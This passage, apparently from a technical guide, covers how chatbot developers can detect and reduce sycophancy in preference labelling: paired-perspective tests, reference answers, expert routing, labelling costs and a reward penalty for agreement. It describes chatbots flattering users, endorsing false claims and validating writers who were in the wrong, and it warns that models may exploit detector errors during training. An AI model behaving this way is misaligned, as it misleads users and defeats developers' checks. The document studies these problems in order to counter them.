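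To test for sycophancy, people should check accepted answers to prompts in which the user was wrong. If they find no errors in a random sample of 300, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such answers are wrong. They should repeat the check during training.

### Questions without an answer key

Some questions, such as whether someone was right to leave a wedding early, have no reference answer for a program to look up. One substitute is a community's verdict. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where readers blamed the writer, 11 chatbots offered emotional validation 50 percentage points more often than the human comments did.

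The researchers also used human responses to build preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred answer matched the human response on whether to validate the writer. Before training on these pairs, a small Llama model validated blamed writers 58 percentage points more often than people did. After training, it validated them 3 points less often than people did on posts kept out of training. This is rare direct evidence that labels based on a reference can reduce social sycophancy. But similar training didn't stop the model from accepting the writer's framing of events.

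A community's verdict is not necessarily correct. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit reflects the norms of its own users and, more broadly, Western and American norms. When a chatbot's answer differs from the forum's verdict, it may reflect different values rather than sycophancy.

#### The paired-perspective test

To separate sycophancy from a difference in values, Cheng, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o retell 1,591 conflicts, in which readers had sided with the writer, from the other party's point of view. They then asked each chatbot for a one-word verdict on both versions. On average, the chatbots told both parties they weren't in the wrong in 48% of conflicts. The figure was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the smallest Llama model. Newer chatbots may do better.

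The test detects inconsistency without anyone having to know who was right. If one party was clearly at fault, clearing both must be a mistake. The test therefore needs conflicts in which someone clearly did wrong, because otherwise clearing both could be correct. The retelling also has to keep the facts the same. If GPT-4o left out the other party's worst behaviour, each verdict might fit the version the chatbot read.

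A low score doesn't prove good judgment, because a chatbot that always blames the person asking would score zero, and so would one that consistently sides with the wrong party. The 48% average also needs a baseline, since a chatbot that cleared each asker at random 70% of the time would clear both in 49% of conflicts. Developers should therefore report all four combinations of verdicts, including how often the chatbot blamed both.

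The same idea can test raters. One group would read the first party's account and another the second party's. Raters in both groups would choose between an answer that supports the person asking and one that doesn't. If they judge the conflict itself, the shares choosing support in the two groups should add up to about 100%. Shares of 85% and 45%, for example, would total 130%, which would suggest that raters reward support regardless of who is asking. The average log-odds of choosing support would be +0.77, so weak optimisation would increase support overall. Nobody appears to have published this test with human raters.

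#### Contested claims and praise

For claims that an audit has labelled contested, the reference answer can describe the main positions and the evidence for each instead of choosing one. The paired version of the check asks the same question once as a supporter and once as an opponent. Both responses should give the same account of the evidence, though their tone may differ.

To test whether a chatbot flatters users about their work, a developer can submit the same poem once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, then compare the assessments. The developer can also plant a known fault, such as a contradiction in an essay or a bug in a program, and check whether the feedback mentions it. The fault serves as a reference answer even when the quality of the work is a matter of taste. These tests are proposals, and they would miss a chatbot that overpraises everyone's work unless the planted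 fault is serious.

### Wrong, outdated and disputed references

References are often wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 GPT-4-written references from MT-Bench, a well-known chatbot test, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. When they put errors into correct references, the judges' average kappa fell to 0.21, below the 0.46 they reached with no reference. Judges sometimes overruled the faulty reference, which a program that computes a verifiable reward can't do, but they usually marked correct answers as wrong.

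Reference answers that repeat a popular misconception are the worst errors for sycophancy, because the labels then reward agreement with it. Suppose 5% of references repeat such a misconception and raters follow the reference 95% of the time. Responses that agree with a user's false claim would win only 9.5% of comparisons overall, but 95% on the affected prompts. Training would then make the chatbot endorse those misconceptions almost every time.

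If medical guidance has changed and the user knows it, an outdated reference makes the user look mistaken, and the labels reward a response that wrongly corrects the user. Each reference should carry its source, its date, the country it applies to and a date for rechecking. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding questions that depended on current news, live prices or changing laws. They also had a second annotator verify each answer independently and sent disagreements to a third person.

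To find errors in an existing set of reference answers, a developer can start with those that raters dispute or that several strong models contradict when answering without seeing the reference. Raters need a button for challenging a reference, and the developer should hold back labels for a challenged question until an expert decides whether the reference is correct. If experts disagree, the question belongs with the contested claims.

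These checks will miss errors that raters and models share, so experts should also verify a random sample of references by working out each answer before they see the reference. If the error rate is near 10%, a sample of 400 estimates it with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The developer can also include a few deliberately wrong references in the rating task, keep the resulting labels out of training, and count how many raters object. If almost none do, raters are copying the reference, and their agreement with it is not evidence that it is right.

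## Choosing and combining remedies within a budget

Few developers can afford to have an expert with search tools spend 15 minutes on every comparison. Mixed pairs make up a small share of most preference data, so the value of an expensive remedy depends on how well the developer can find those pairs.

### Pay and labour supply

Advertised pay for training and rating chatbots varies widely. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a page on the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, listed platforms' rates of $24 to $300 for US residents in law, medicine and finance. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. These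 are all advertised rates and don't measure what people earn.

The developer pays more than the rater receives. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test AI models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 and paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). At that ratio, the client pays about $1.50 for each dollar a contractor receives.

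There seems to be no reliable public figure for the size of the whole expert-labelling market, but Mercor gives a sense of it. According to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026), the company's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, and investors valued it at $20 billion in November. Much of this revenue comes from work other than preference labels, such as writing model answers and grading criteria.

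Mercor's chief executive says its network includes more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). But only about 30,000 professionals work through the company in a given week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language account of these workers' lives. Judging 100,000 comparisons at 15 minutes each takes 25,000 hours, or one week for 2,500 people working ten hours each. That is a twelfth of Mercor's weekly workforce, and only some of that workforce will know the subject.

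The same account describes a writer whose project stopped two days after she joined and was then cancelled. Her next project began on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice, and she worked until she had to sleep. Developers who buy labels in sudden bursts should expect tired raters and plan to train new ones each time.

### The remedies compared

The costs below assume wages of $15 an hour for crowdworkers and $100 for experts. With Mercor's margin, the developer pays $22.50 and $150 an hour, respectively. The crowdworker wage is based on the experiments described earlier, which paid between $12 and $20, and the expert wage is within the advertised range.

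| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence on sycophancy | Cost per comparison | What limits scale | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party rating | Rater shares the user's belief or has pride at stake | Indirect: users rate agreeable chatbots highly | $0.75 for two minutes | Missing context | Private errors, personal conflicts |
| Domain experts | Ignorance | Indirect: experts know much more on hard questions | $37.50 for 15 minutes | Supply of specialists | Medicine, law, science |
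| More time | Haste | Indirect: unhurried readers are far more accurate | $3.00 for eight minutes | Fewer labels per hour | Claims raters can check for themselves |
| Fact-checking tools | Ignorance, false beliefs | Indirect: mixed results on single claims | $1.50 per claim | Over-reliance on wrong verdicts | Claims that published sources settle |
| Reference answers for raters | Ignorance, false beliefs | Indirect: raters can follow them, but nobody compared raters without them | $0.75, plus about $150 per reference | Writing and updating references | Questions that recur |
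| Automatic checks | All causes in the rater | Direct but mixed | Little beyond the reference | Few questions have checkable answers | Mathematics, code, short factual answers |

The $150 for a reference pays for an hour of an expert's time, which is how long each of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions took. If 50 comparisons share one reference, it adds $3 to the cost of each.

### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

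| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers label everything | $75,000 |
| Crowdworkers label everything, and one expert relabels a tenth | $450,000 |
| Crowdworkers label everything, and two experts relabel a tenth | $825,000 |
| One expert labels everything | $3.75 million |

These totals depend heavily on hourly pay. At the job board's median of $50 an hour, crowd labels would cost $250,000 instead of $75,000. If every comparison needed an attorney at $400 an hour, the expert plan would cost $15 million.

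The totals also don't show what the money buys. Suppose crowdworkers choose the endorsing answer in 60% of mixed pairs and experts choose it in 35%. For every 100 mixed pairs that experts relabel, the developer gains 25 correct labels on balance. The price of each corrected pair is then

cost per corrected pair = price of an expert label / (share of relabelled pairs that are mixed × fall in the agreement win rate).

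The table applies this to the plan in which one expert relabels a tenth of the comparisons. It counts only the experts' $375,000. The middle columns show how the cost changes with the share of all comparisons that are mixed pairs.

| Mixed pairs the screen finds | Cost if 1% are mixed | Cost if 5% are mixed | Cost if 10% are mixed | Agreement win rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random choice) | $15,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 | 57.5% |
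| 40% | $3,750 | $750 | $375 | 50% |
| 80% | $1,875 | $375 | $188 | 40% |

With these win rates, the screen has to find more than 40% of mixed pairs before the labels as a whole stop rewarding agreement, however rare those pairs are. Even above that threshold, the pairs it misses keep a win rate of 60%. If they have something in common, such as a subject or a style of flattery, training will still increase agreement on similar prompts.

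Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit found a claim in about 42,000 of at most 150,000 examples, or 28%. In HH-RLHF, exactly one answer agreed inappropriately in about 15% of the comparisons that contained a claim. Multiplying these percentages gives a rough estimate that only 4% of comparisons are mixed pairs, though the true share will differ between datasets.

A developer can avoid the search by making mixed pairs from questions that already have references, and no expert has to label them. If a reference lowers the win rate from 60% to 22%, the figure in the earlier hypothetical, and 50 pairs share each reference, a corrected pair costs about $10. These pairs may not resemble what users write, so they can't replace labels on real conversations.

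### Studies of routing

Routing means sending only selected items to more expensive raters or checks. Miranda and colleagues proposed it for preference labels in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), which introduced MultiPref. They aimed to learn which comparisons to give to people and which to a model.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The developer then ranks the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice than the other answer. The developer keeps the labels at the top of the ranking and reverses, without human review, those at the bottom, where the reward model scores the other answer much higher. People label pairs from the uncertain region next to the reversed ones. The next round of training gives these human labels several times the weight of the others, and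 the process repeats.

On HH-RLHF, this raised agreement with human choices on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling only 6% of the data. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs achieved little. Without any human labels, five rounds of self-correction barely changed accuracy. A chatbot trained on the routed labels beat its starting version 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels.

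However, Xu and colleagues measured success by agreement with the original human labels. Those labels tend to favour inappropriate agreement, so a method that reproduces them perfectly also reproduces their bias. The study shows that routing can replace most human labels with little loss of fidelity, but the human labels it uses must be better than those it was built to match.

#### Sending experts what the judge doesn't know

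A model judge's uncertainty about an item can have two sources. People may disagree about the item, which another label won't resolve, or the judge may lack information about how people would label it, which another label would supply. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two. The judge predicts what share of annotators will give each label, and a regression on existing labels estimates how many real labels that prediction is worth. If the prediction is worth five labels and the item already has ten, the judge's lack of information matters little, even if the annotators are evenly split.

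Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people for whether one sentence followed from the other. With a budget for a tenth of the items, choosing by the judge's ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3. The judge's ignorance was about the same for all the items, so choosing by it gave a similar selection to choosing by fewest labels. A developer should try the fewest-labels rule first because it is simpler.

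The judge's stated confidence was useless for routing. In a second experiment, the judge predicted the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when the description allowed almost perfect predictions.

#### Combining people and models at scale

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined human and AI labels to clean 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People first verified a small set under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual questions. The team then tested a reward model trained on AI-labelled pairs against the human-verified set. Wherever the model made a mistake, the system found similar unlabelled pairs and had language models label them, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, the process continued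 without people.

In a test of a single round, filtering by language models alone improved the average score on reward-model benchmarks by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation improved it by 2.3. How the annotators worked made an even larger difference. The gain was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and two answers, 1.1 when they also had guidelines written for each item, and 3.2 when they used search engines, AI assistants and the full protocol.

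This is useful evidence for spending on how raters check answers rather than on more raters. The same annotators worked under all three conditions, but they rated different sets of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The smallest gain may therefore come from differences between the sets. The full protocol also combined several aids, and none of the benchmarks measured sycophancy.

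### When everyone is wrong together

Most routing rules send a pair to experts when raters are unsure or disagree, but a persuasive endorsement of a popular misconception may cause neither. Suppose two crowdworkers and a model judge label each pair independently, and the developer sends a pair to experts unless all three agree. If all three prefer the response that endorses the misconception, the experts won't see that pair.

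| Chance that each chooses the endorsing answer | Pairs sent to experts | Pairs where all three endorse the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 22% |
| 80% | 48% | 51% |
| 95% | 14% | 86% |

The rule misses more endorsements as they become more persuasive. Real raters and judges share sources of error, so they will agree on wrong answers more often than this table implies.

Sending experts only the comparisons on which a model judge and the crowd disagree could miss many labels that experts would change. On the MultiPref comparisons where the expert and crowd majorities differed, Jha found that three model judges sided with the crowd 40 to 46% of the time. The rule would leave all of those labels unchanged. Selecting comparisons between closely matched models wouldn't help either, because experts and crowdworkers differed about as often when one model was much better than the other.

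Automatic cleaning has the same weakness. One of the filters that Liu and colleagues used keeps any pair that the reward model already ranks the same way as the label, without a new check. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes other ways to find suspect labels, including scores from a model judge, small gaps in reward and votes among public reward models. All of these methods can pass a flattering answer if the models doing the checking also score it higher.

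#### Routing on the user's claim

A developer can also select pairs by what the user wrote, whether or not the raters agree:

1. A model reads the prompt without the answers and lists any claims the user makes or implies.
2. A grader checks whether the two answers differ in how far they accept each claim.
3. If they differ, a model from another family judges the claim without seeing that a user believes it.
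4. Claims that look false, or that the model can't settle, go to a reference answer if one exists and otherwise to an expert.
5. A random sample of all other pairs also goes to experts, to estimate what the rule misses.

The second step alone would select too many pairs. If 28% of prompts contain a claim and the answers differ in agreement in 60% of those comparisons, as they did in HH-RLHF, about 17,000 of 100,000 pairs qualify. Expert labels for all of them would cost about $630,000, or roughly $600 per corrected pair. The check in the third step should reduce the cost, but it will miss some misconceptions that the model shares, and the random sample shows how many.

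Disagreement between raters remains a useful second signal because it helps find errors that don't involve a claim. No published study appears to have compared the two signals on mixed pairs, but a developer could do so cheaply by applying both to pairs that experts have already labelled.

### Correcting the reward instead of the labels

The main alternative to better labels is to leave them alone and subtract points for agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims:

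corrected score = score − λ × A × F.

A is 1 if the answer endorses the user's claim and 0 if it doesn't. F is 1 if the claim is false and 0 otherwise. For a prompt with a false claim, the size of the penalty is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(M₁/M₀)),

where β is the strength of optimisation, M₁ is the average of e^(β × score) over the starting model's endorsing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the earlier example with a 60% agreement win rate and a strength of 5, λ is 0.41, which is exactly the gap in score. Agreement stays at 50% instead of rising to 88%.

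Because λ depends on exponentials and not on average scores, it also reflects rare, persuasive answers. In the earlier example where one endorsing answer in 20 was highly persuasive, the formula gives a penalty of 0.79, which holds agreement at 50% instead of 98%. However, the penalty is the same for every endorsing answer, so nearly all the remaining endorsements are persuasive ones, and the model agrees more convincingly than before, though no more often.

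Calculating λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all false claims, which holds agreement steady only on average. They describe their analysis of the correction as theoretical, but cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers.

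#### The detectors

The penalty needs one detector for agreement and another for false claims. To detect agreement, the developer could use a language model, train a small classifier, or read the signal from the chatbot's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues warn that answers often agree by implication or selective framing, and that the chatbot may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

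Suppose that, in the 60% example, a fifth of endorsing answers agree only by implication and the detector misses them. With the penalty of 0.41, the trained model endorses the false claim 70% of the time, and two-thirds of its endorsements are now implied. Even if a larger penalty eliminated every detectable endorsement, the model would still agree 60% of the time.

If the detector marks a true claim as false, the penalty discourages the model from agreeing with a user who is right. The developer should therefore test both detectors on expert-labelled pairs, including true claims and soft endorsements, and repeat the test on new answers during training.

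#### What each approach does better

Better labels can specifically lower the scores of the most persuasive endorsements, which a uniform penalty can't do. They also teach the reward model which corrections are clear, kind and complete. If a claim detector used for routing misses a pair, that pair keeps its ordinary label.

The penalty applies to answers the model writes during training, which no rater has seen, and a developer can adjust it without buying new labels. It also works when raters know the truth but prefer the comforting answer. It is hardest to apply to social sycophancy, because "false" has no clear meaning when a user asks whether they were right to leave a party early.

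The two approaches work well together. A developer can also use the expert labels it buys for routed pairs to test the detectors, and can apply the penalty to false claims on which the agreement win rate stays above 50% after the labels improve.

### Choosing by type of question

A developer can put each prompt through the following sequence and stop at the first description that fits.

1. **The prompt contains no claim and asks for no judgment of the user.** Ordinary third-party labels are enough, with users' ratings for matters of taste.
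2. **A program can check the answer.** Use a verifiable reward, add users who are right and users who are wrong to the training questions, and have people inspect a sample of accepted answers.
3. **A reference exists, or enough comparisons will share one to justify writing it.** Show it to third-party raters and tell them to put correctness first.
4. **Published sources can settle the claim.** Give third-party raters short quotations and enough time to read them, and hide any AI verdict until they have chosen. Send unresolved claims to experts.
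5. **The claim needs specialist knowledge.** Have two experts in that specialty judge the pair independently and discuss any disagreement.
6. **Experts disagree about the claim.** Write a reference that describes the main positions, and check that supporters and opponents of the claim receive the same account of the evidence.
7. **The user wants a verdict on their own conduct or work.** Decide in advance how much validation is acceptable and write it into the instructions. Rewrite the prompt in the third person where possible, and test raters with both sides of the same conflict.

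For factual claims, the developer should then measure the agreement win rate for each type of question, using endorsing answers from the latest model. If a rate stays above 50% because raters don't know the claim is false, the raters need better evidence. If they know it is false and still choose the endorsing answer, the developer should change the instructions, and if that fails, apply the penalty or leave those pairs out of training.
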